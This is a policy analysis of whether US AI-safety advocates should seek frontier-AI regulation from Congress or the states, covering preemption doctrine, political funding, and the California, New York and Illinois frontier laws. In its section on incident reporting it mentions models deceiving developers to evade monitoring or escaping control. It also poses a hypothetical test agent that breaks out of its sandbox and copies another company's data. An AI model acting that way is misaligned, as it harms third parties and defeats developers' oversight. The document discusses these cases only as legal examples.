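# Congress or the States: Where AI-Safety Advocates in the United States Should Put Their Effort

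## What are the two routes, and who has to choose between them?

The U.S. Congress and the fifty state legislatures can each regulate the companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). AI-safety advocates are people and groups who seek rules to prevent the most capable AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, such as mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The rules they want apply mainly to frontier developers, the few companies that train those systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each law defines "frontier" differently, based on computing power, cost or revenue.

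Advocates can seek these rules from Congress, which means helping to elect allies, winning them committee seats and drafting federal bills. Or they can seek them from the states, which means getting laws passed and then strengthening, enforcing and defending them. They can do both, but their money, staff and political goodwill are limited.

By December 2026, California and New York had enacted laws aimed at frontier developers, and other states had passed various AI laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes states as acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation". Several bills and drafts were circulating in Congress in early December, but lawmakers had not agreed on the core ideas or on whether a federal law should override state laws, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on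 preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, which begins on 3 January 2027, but President Donald Trump, a Republican, has resisted most AI regulation.

Two state legislators who wrote frontier-AI laws ran for Congress in 2026, and one of them, Scott Wiener, won. Wiener is a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, best known for his work on housing. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed his first AI-safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed his second, SB 53, in September 2025. In November 2026 Wiener won the House seat that Nancy Pelosi is leaving, in a tight race against a fellow Democrat she had endorsed (Lotz 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*).

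Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, has a master's degree in computer science and spent almost a decade in the technology industry. He worked for part of that time at the software company Palantir, which he quit over its work on immigration enforcement, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). He co-authored New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in late 2025. He then lost the June 2026 Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan.

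### How a bill becomes law at each level

A member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces a federal bill, which then goes to a committee. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing and whether to schedule a markup, the meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Most bills never get that far. Those that do need a simple majority in the House, but in the Senate they usually need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president can then sign it or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

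The new Congress has at least 259 Democrats and 173 Republicans in the House and a 56–44 Democratic majority in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A united Democratic party can therefore pass an AI bill in the House without Republican votes, but it needs four Republicans in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican representatives, so Trump's view of a bill matters a great deal. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a ban on superintelligence, thinks Trump may be persuadable. He told McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, that Trump "changes his mind every day". MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* lists hearings and investigations, which don't need the president's signature, as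 options for the majority if legislation stalls.

Certain budget bills are exempt from the 60-vote rule. In 2025, one of them included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws until the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Members also attach contested measures to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. In November 2026, as Lau and colleagues describe, lawmakers were trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so any left pending in December 2026 have to start again in January.

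A state bill goes through much the same stages as a federal one: committee, floor vote, second chamber (Nebraska has only one) and governor. But it can move quickly, because most state senates have no equivalent of the 60-vote rule and one party often holds both the legislature and the governorship. Bores told Tech Brew, in *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill*, that he sent a first draft of the RAISE Act to the major developers in August 2024. The legislature passed the bill the following June, and Hochul signed it about sixteen months after he sent the draft.

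Bores also likes to point out that Congress passed 27 laws in 2023 and New York passed 774. As he says himself, New York regularly lets laws expire and renews them. The comparison somewhat overstates the state's lead because the raw count includes renewals as well as new statutes.

The governor is often the hard part of passing a state bill. New York Governor Hochul vetoed 140 of the 856 bills that reached her in 2025, about one in six, according to WAMC's *Democrat Chloe Pierce wins race for NY's 107th Assembly seat* (2026). Legislatures can override a veto, usually with a two-thirds vote, but that often means fighting a governor from their own party. New York governors can also negotiate changes to a bill after it has passed, called chapter amendments, so the law that takes effect may differ from the text legislators voted for in June.

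Lobbyists lobby governors as hard as they lobby legislators, with mixed results. In May 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

The federal government can also intervene in state legislation without passing a law. In February 2026 the White House told the Republican leader of Utah's Senate in writing that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. A state House committee had approved the bill without dissent. It died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

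### How federal law displaces state law

Federal law can override a state law even after the governor has signed it, because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law supreme. Lawyers call this preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer from the Congressional Research Service, sorts preemption into types by how Congress makes its intention known. To see how the types differ, suppose a state orders every frontier developer to report serious safety incidents to a state office within three days, and the office publishes the reports.

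Express preemption is the simplest form. If Congress passes an act containing the words "no state may enforce a law on the reporting of AI incidents", the three-day rule can no longer be enforced. Lawyers can still argue about exactly what the act covers, such as whether the state may go on publishing reports that companies send in voluntarily. Courts decide such questions largely on the wording of the statute.

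Even if a federal law doesn't mention the states, a court may find that Congress meant to displace state law. Courts find field preemption when federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves the states no room, or when the federal interest in the subject is dominant. The Supreme Court has treated nuclear safety as such a field. If a federal agency licensed AI developers and prescribed the form, deadline and recipient of every incident report, a court could find the three-day rule preempted even if a company could easily file both reports.

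Conflict preemption requires an actual conflict between federal and state law, which can take two forms. The first is that a company cannot obey both laws, for example because federal law orders it to keep an incident secret for thirty days while investigators work, and the state wants a report in three. The Supreme Court has found impossibility even where a company could have avoided breaking the law by taking its product off the market. The second is that the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. For example, federal law might promise confidentiality to companies that report voluntarily, in the hope that they will be candid. A company could obey both laws, but if the state published everything, the company might be less candid, and a court could strike down the state rule for that reason.

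A federal rule is a "floor" if states may set stricter rules and a "ceiling" if they may not. Suppose Congress requires a report within ten days. In either case, the federal deadline would override a state's thirty-day deadline. A state could keep a three-day deadline if the federal rule is a floor, but if it is a ceiling, the deadline would be ten days everywhere.

A one-page guide from Duke University (2022) defines floor preemption as an express preemption clause plus a savings clause, which here protects stricter state laws. The Clean Water Act is an example. ChangeLab Solutions notes that the act lets states set tougher pollution standards than the federal ones, and that states have done so. By contrast, in 2016, less than a month after Vermont's law on labelling genetically modified food took effect, President Obama signed a federal act that barred such state laws and replaced them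 with a far weaker standard.

A federal ceiling is worse than a floor only if the federal rule is weaker than the best state rule, though advocates tend to hear "floor" as good and "ceiling" as bad. A federal ceiling of two days would be stricter than the invented state's law, and it would apply in all fifty states. With a floor, somebody has to decide which law is stricter, and that can be hard. For example, it is unclear whether a three-day deadline that covers only deaths is more protective than a ten-day deadline that covers every serious incident. Even a carefully worded clause doesn't settle everything. Adkins and colleagues warn that a court can find implied preemption even where a statute has an express clause, and that the Supreme Court has been inconsistent about its own presumption in favour of state law.

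A moratorium without a federal rule differs from all of these because there would be no state or federal deadline for a set number of years. That would be unusual, since Congress typically replaces the state rules it removes, according to a review of how it handled earlier technologies in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025). Fu and Phillips-Robins add that the Supreme Court does not let Congress bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates the private companies involved.

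The main attempts so far to override state AI laws have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed replacing that ban with a federal minimum that states could exceed.

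### Who is choosing, and what they can spend

Donors have the most freedom to choose, and the large sums on public record are in federal elections. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour more government oversight of AI, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. But Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, puts Anthropic's share at $20 million. Either way, Anthropic is paying for much of the campaign for rules that would bind it, and Wiener's opponents criticised him for accepting the help. Riccardi's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* reports that Tomorrow Together, a smaller Democratic group, spent $6.5 million in the midterms on candidates who want more regulation.

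Leading the Future, a super PAC on the other side, has $125 million, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

Advocacy groups choose where to put their people. In Washington, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supports mandatory audits of all frontier AI developers. A newer group, Irreplaceable, has started a seven-figure campaign to halt frontier development. These goals are different enough that money spent on one may not advance the other.

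At state level, advocates work through coalitions. Gioino counts 55 organisations behind the RAISE Act, some of them concerned with chatbots in schools rather than catastrophe. In June 2026, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against a proposed three-year federal freeze on their laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group rather than an AI-safety one, makes the legal case against federal override. Bores now works somewhere between the state and federal levels. His nonprofit, Who Decides, had raised $10 million by September 2026 and is seeking another $20 million in 2027. It plans to work through existing organisations in eleven battleground states on a common Democratic agenda for AI.

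A state lawmaker considering a run for Congress also has to choose, and that choice is close to all-or-nothing. Wiener cannot write California's next frontier bill from Washington, where he will be one of 435 representatives and among the most junior. His move should be judged by its counterfactual impact, the difference it makes compared with his staying in Sacramento. Little is lost there if someone of similar skill takes over his work, but more is lost if nobody does. Fiefia chose to stay in state politics. After his bill failed, he beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

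A career is the clearest example of a resource that can't go to both routes, and staff time is nearly as clear. The calendar makes the conflict worse. Wiener wants "very strong action" from Congress within its first 100 days, which run to mid-April 2027, and most state legislatures do much of their year's work in those same months. Someone negotiating audit language with a House committee in March is therefore unavailable to testify in Albany.

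The two routes also compete for money, though less than it seems. US tax law bars charities that take deductible gifts from campaigning for or against candidates, so a foundation that can fund only such charities does not have to choose between Wiener's race and defending a state law in court. It can pay for the lawyers, or for research at either level. A wealthy individual can fund either the race or the legal defence, so they do have to choose.

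Other goods are not used up. Legal text written for one route can be reused in the other, and Fiefia's Utah bill and the federal FRONTIER Act use the same threshold for a frontier model, 10^26 computing operations in training. Public concern also counts in both places, and an Associated Press poll in September 2026 found that 64 percent of Americans think AI has developed "too fast". Political capital, the favours and goodwill that a politician can use to help pass a contested bill, mostly stays where the politician earned it. A state senator who is owed a favour by the governor cannot use it with a committee chair in Washington, so political capital is a rival good for advocates only when the politician moves between state and federal government.

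## What is the case for each route?

Few people in this debate want one level of government to do everything. They disagree about which should act first and how much freedom the other should keep in the meantime. Some safety advocates would start with Congress, and so would much of the AI industry, for very different reasons.

### Federal first

A federal law binds every developer in the country, and Congress has powers that no state has, most clearly over chip exports. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe, although none had shipped by then. State legislators have no say over those licences, but one proposal in Congress for this year's defence bill would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

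Congress also has more money and can impose tougher penalties. In June 2026 Trahan and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte of California, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which became the basis for the FRONTIER Act. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, though Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate bill. Large frontier developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them access to their records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation per day. In return, the draft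 would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models.

Safety advocates disagreed about whether that was a good trade. One safety group complained that the June draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, called the FRONTIER Act a "positive step" in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). The column rated the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but expressed doubt that Congress would pass it without weakening it.

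Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, suggests as a rule of thumb that states have the best claim to regulate local matters of health and safety, and the federal government to regulate interstate commerce and national security. Companies sell frontier models in every state, so Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, concludes that in an ideal world the federal government would be their main regulator, but he concedes that we don't live in one. His federal priorities include testing models for national-security risks, improving security at the companies that build them and enforcing chip controls.

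In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026), senior policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supports both state and federal safety laws, argues that developers have no clear legal obligations, federal agencies have no formal direction, and the public can't tell who is supposed to be in charge. He thinks lawmakers are wasting political capital on the preemption fight and should judge a bill by whether it improves oversight of advanced AI, even if it leaves some federal–state questions open. This advice is sensible but hard to follow. Courts can find that a federal law implicitly preempts state laws, so leaving the question open is a risk for the states. Preemption is also the reason many of the Republicans whose votes a bill needs would vote for it.

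While Knapp is arguing for a bill, Eric Neyman, who has written about political donations for several years, argued in October 2025 that people worried about AI should give to Alex Bores's campaign for the House. Most of his reasoning also applies to Wiener or any other ally there. He described three ways such a member could matter.

One way is through spending bills. According to Neyman, Congress passes a budget of about $7 trillion each year and, in many years, a second bill worth trillions more. An individual representative can often redirect a tiny fraction of that money, and Neyman thought a member who put AI safety first could plausibly get $1 billion for it. This is a little harder than the $7 trillion suggests, because much of that sum goes to Social Security, Medicare and interest on the debt, which Congress doesn't vote on each year.

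A member of Congress can also improve other people's AI bills by adding safety provisions or focusing existing ones more on catastrophic risk. Neyman expected colleagues to listen to Bores because so few of them knew the subject. Neyman wrote that Bores might be the only member of Congress who had any expertise in AI safety and made it a priority.

The most ambitious way is to sponsor a major safety bill. Neyman did not think one could pass in the politics of 2025, but he thought that could change quickly if the public became more frightened of AI or if a president friendlier to regulation took office in 2029. He thought Bores could then sponsor a federal counterpart to California's SB 1047.

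Neyman also valued the seat as a step to higher office, since House members sometimes become senators, governors or cabinet secretaries. He gave Bores only a few percent chance of reaching each of these offices, but some of them carry a lot of influence over AI. The commerce secretary, for example, runs the department that evaluates frontier models and licenses chip exports.

Some of this has become outdated in a year. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who is studying for a master's degree in computer science, guessed in March 2026 that perhaps 25 of his 430 or so colleagues were following AI policy seriously, according to MeriTalk's *Beyer Says Lawmakers Are Behind on AI Policy, Calls for Bipartisan Action*. In November he and two other members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and Lau and colleagues put its membership at more than two dozen. Wiener's expertise will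 therefore be less rare than Neyman assumed Bores's would be, but he will also have colleagues to co-sponsor a bill.

Public opinion has moved as Neyman hoped. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Bores told Gioino in September that sixteen members of Congress had contacted him in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The country does not yet have a friendlier president, and the next presidential election is in November 2028.

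### States first

Fiefia, the Utah Republican, says in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that Congress is in gridlock and "can't act". Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania, told NPR she was only "mildly interested" in what Washington was doing, because it takes too long.

The record mostly supports them. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has introduced 67 bills to the House Science Committee since 2015, and one has become law, according to TechCrunch's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*. Eleven AI bills cleared that committee in July 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, when Obernolte, who was promoting them, called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Later that month, the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the election concerned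 electricity costs, according to News From The States' *Dumbfounds us all* (2026).

Meanwhile, 38 states adopted more than 100 AI laws in the first eleven months of 2025, but that total overstates how much they have done about catastrophic risk. TechCrunch cites a study that found that 69 percent of those laws put no requirements on AI developers. Many concern deepfakes, disclosure or the government's own use of AI. Trahan's office names only three states with frontier safety laws: California, New York and Illinois.

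Three states could be enough, because the main developers all want to do business in California and New York. A company that has to publish a safety plan for its model in California has no reason to write a different one for Ohio, and people in Ohio can read the plan too. Knapp wants a federal law but thinks these states are more likely to set a "de-facto national standard" than to start a fifty-state patchwork. This works better for safety plans, which cover the model itself, than for incident reports, which a company can send to California officials alone.

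Advocates also argue that industry has less power to block bills in the states. Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode AI argued in a statement published by Common Sense Media that technology companies want to take power away from the states because they know they can stall legislation in Congress. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls state lawmakers a "backstop" for two decades of congressional failure to put guardrails on technology. But both were objecting to federal override, and neither showed that state legislatures are harder to lobby; Fiefia's bill died after a single letter from Washington.

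Bores told TechCrunch that he supports a national AI policy, but he argues that states can move faster on new risks. He thinks Congress should solve the problem before it stops the states from trying. When the House proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, he and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the co-author of the RAISE Act, called it "abdication" in the New York State Senate's *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, similarly told NPR that she likes the idea of strong federal legislation and wants states to keep their powers until it exists.

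States can also try different rules and see which work. Fiefia calls them "laboratories of democracy", and Beyer, who sits in Congress, makes the same point. One answer to the fear of fifty incompatible sets of rules is the national task force on state AI policy that Fiefia leads with Monique Priestley, a Democratic representative in Vermont. According to Broadband Breakfast, he has said it exists partly so that legislators in different states can coordinate their bills.

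But Fiefia wants to divide the work between the states and the federal government. At a panel on 1 December 2026, Keith reports, he said the states should keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The best-known Republican on the states' side would therefore leave to Washington the risks that AI-safety advocates care most about. His Utah bill is hard to reconcile with that division, because it would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. He plans to bring it back. The two positions are consistent if he sees state frontier laws as a stopgap, which seems the fairest reading. On the same panel he criticised the proposed three-year preemption, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

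Much of the writing for the states' side isn't about catastrophe either. In *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees* (2025), Maryland state senator Katie Fry Hester and psychologist Gary Marcus call the states the only actors in a position to lead. They mention liability for catastrophic damage, but most of their examples are harms such as discriminatory lending, election deepfakes and invasive workplace surveillance. A state can do a great deal about those harms within its own borders, but their case is weaker for a model that a company trains in one state, runs in a second and sells in all fifty.

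### Both, in sequence

Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, told the December panel that Congress should find the strongest protections already tested in the states and match them in a federal law that sets a national minimum. If that law is strong enough, he argued, Congress doesn't need to override state rules in general, because ordinary conflict preemption can settle direct clashes between state and federal law.

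Other groups have asked for the same order of events. Check My Ads published a letter against the Great American AI Act from a coalition whose signatories include teachers' and public employees' unions and the AI Now Institute. The coalition wrote, "Set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it", and asked Congress to leave each state law alone until it can offer far stronger protection on the same subject. Transparency International U.S. (2025) published a letter from a whistleblower coalition that wants Congress to build on state safety laws and add federal protection for employees who report dangers at AI companies.

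Among groups focused on the safety of advanced AI, the Alliance for Secure AI comes closest to this position, since it lobbies at both levels and Knapp treats the state laws as standards worth having. ARI and Encode have worked mainly to keep the states free to legislate. In mid-2026 they and other groups gathered thousands of petition signatures against the draft's preemption clause from voters in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, according to ARI's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*. In November Trahan proposed the change to a floor. It is unclear whether the petitions influenced that proposal.

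People who favour this sequence disagree about what should happen to state laws once Congress acts. Suppose Congress copies California's rules on safety plans into federal law. Under Butler's approach, New York could still pass stricter rules the following year. Bullock would let Congress stop states from legislating on safety plans, but not on anything else. He suggests that a federal bill with transparency rules and whistleblower protections for frontier developers could displace the parts of SB 53 on those two subjects and leave everything else in force. He expects Congress and the states to settle the boundary over many years, as they did with electricity and aviation, because nobody can tell in advance what problems a new technology will cause.

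Bullock also treats preemption as something to bargain with. In November 2025, when he wrote, Republicans who wanted to override state laws needed seven Democratic senators, so they had to offer some real federal regulation in return. Since the election, Democrats have instead needed four Republicans, and preemption is one of the few things they can offer them. If Democrats insist on a federal floor that states can exceed, they have less to trade. They may already be having this trouble, since Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes by the end of November, and she may go ahead without him.

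Companies' worries about state laws could help win the missing votes in Congress. Federal regulation is most likely when companies fear a growing number of state rules more than any single federal rule, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). If that is right, state laws help a federal campaign even before anyone copies them.

"Do both, states first" gives donors an order of priority but not a way to divide their money between the two. An advocate who accepts all of Butler's argument may still have to decide, in January 2027, whether to hire one more person in Albany or in Washington.

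### The industry's case for one national standard

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), wants one set of rules that a company can follow in all fifty states, and says that preemption "for its own sake" isn't the objective. He gave the December panel the example of some online safety laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the collection or storage of the personal information needed to do so. He also worries that states will define AI products differently, and that small firms will pull out of states where compliance is too hard.

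Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) asks for temporary preemption on similar grounds, arguing that large firms may be able to absorb the cost of inconsistent rules but startups cannot. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer's *1,000 AI Bills* (2025) stresses the number of proposals, counting almost eight new AI bills a day in the first months of 2025. Most such bills fail. CCIA's own tally for the year was 1,134 state bills introduced and 131 enacted, or about 12 percent.

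CCIA's chief economist also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate is a forecast about economic growth and is little evidence of what any company spends on complying with state law.

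Leading the Future, the super PAC that spent more than $7.6 million against Bores, makes a blunter case. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto told TechCrunch that a patchwork of state laws would "slow us in the race against China". Nathan Leamer, who runs its advocacy arm, supports overriding state laws even if Congress passes no new AI protections, because he thinks existing fraud and product liability law is enough. The "national standard" would then consist mostly of laws that predate the technology. Even Lieu, who is open to preemption, rejects that, saying in Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025) that state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing".

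In *Who regulates AI*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, one of the super PAC's backers, argues that the Constitution gave Congress power over interstate commerce because conflicting state policies had threatened to break up the country, and that AI models cross state lines. This is a good argument for a federal law, but a weaker one for stopping the states from acting before there is one.

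The industry's complaint about cost is more convincing for AI products in general than for frontier models. Fiefia's bill reserved its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year, which no startup does. Bullock wrote in late 2025 that the state AI laws then in effect placed no significant burden on developers. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders told TechCrunch that companies already comply with stricter European rules. The complaint would be stronger if a dozen states each required an audit to its own standard. Schruers has asked what an AI audit would measure, and safety advocates need an answer whichever route they choose.

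Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both already support disclosure, transparency and third-party audits. They may not agree on much more. Gioino recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate committee to regulate his industry in 2023, but told another two years later that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". An advocate who goes to Congress with industry support can probably get a transparency law, but should not count on that support for a law that lets the government stop a dangerous release.

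### Where the positions part

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much local control is worth for its own sake. Most of it turns on questions of fact:

- Can Congress pass a serious frontier AI law while Trump is president, given that Fiefia, Schruers and Butler all doubted in December 2026 that a comprehensive one would pass within a year?
- Do the laws in California, New York and Illinois change how companies build and test their models, or mainly what they publish?
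- Can those laws survive a challenge from the White House, the courts or a later Congress?
- Does each new state law make industry readier to accept a strong federal one, or only keener to override the states?
- How much of the catastrophic risk can only federal powers reduce, such as control of chip exports and testing for national-security threats?
- How much can one junior member of the House change in a spending bill or an AI bill?
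- Will a politician who put AI safety first in a state legislature still put it first in Congress?
- Does a dollar spent on winning a House seat reduce the risk by more than a dollar spent on passing or defending a state law?

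## What do the state laws already passed require of AI developers?

California, New York and Illinois have passed versions of the same law, starting with California in September 2025. The laws require frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow that plan, and report serious safety incidents to the state. They don't limit how dangerous a model may be, and no official can use them to stop a release on safety grounds. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using the same "core regulatory template".

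### Which companies and which risks

All three laws apply to any company that has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including fine-tuning and other later training. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", the companies that, together with their affiliates, also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

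A startup with a huge training run and little revenue must still report serious incidents and publish some basic facts about its model, but the main fines don't apply to it because the penalty clauses in all three laws name only large developers.

The laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. In the text of SB 53 reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm also has to come about in one of three ways:

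- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois use the same definition. It leaves out gradual harms such as job losses, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

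### What developers must publish and report

The central document is the frontier AI framework, which a large developer must write, publish on its website and comply with. SB 53 lists ten topics the framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does then, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. The company decides what the framework says on each topic. It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

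Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report for each new model. A small developer's report needs little more than a release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in its system card, the technical document that large developers already tend to publish with a new model. The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

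Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send officials a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
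- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

This definition could miss events that most people would call serious. Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent on hacking tasks, and the agent breaks out of its test environment, enters another company's servers and copies private data. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to a few million dollars. The first three categories probably don't apply. The fourth might, if the agent deceived the developer, but the developer could argue that the test was designed to provoke such behaviour, or that the episode didn't show a higher risk of catastrophe. The developer could reasonably conclude that it had nothing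 to report.

The table lists the main terms of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
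| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after forming a reasonable belief | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
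| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration and fees for large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
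| First public-safety report by the state | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

The later New York and Illinois laws are stricter than California's on reporting times and repeat offences. They also bar a large developer from building, releasing or running a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Neither statute makes approval depend on whether the model is safe, although the requirement resembles a licence.

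California and Illinois bar developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. This protection covers only employees whose job includes "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer on another team who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking and so is of limited help if the danger doesn't break any law.

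### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out its annual independent audit as the significant step beyond the other two laws. The auditor must have experience with people who understand frontier-model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted versions of what it publishes, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

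The auditor's report must state whether the company "substantially complied" with the duties to publish and follow a framework, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the model is safe or the framework is any good, so a company with lax thresholds and excellent record-keeping could pass. State officials can also request the report, but the act entitles them only to a redacted copy.

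Even so, this is more than either larger state got, and it passed easily. Senators wrote the text as amendments to an older bill between 11 and 21 May 2026, and the House approved it on 27 May. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House, with Republicans among the co-sponsors. This is good evidence that states can move fast. It also suggests that a clause that is hard to pass in one state can pass easily in another a year later.

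### What New York gave up for a signature

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger than the version that will take effect. It barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reported.

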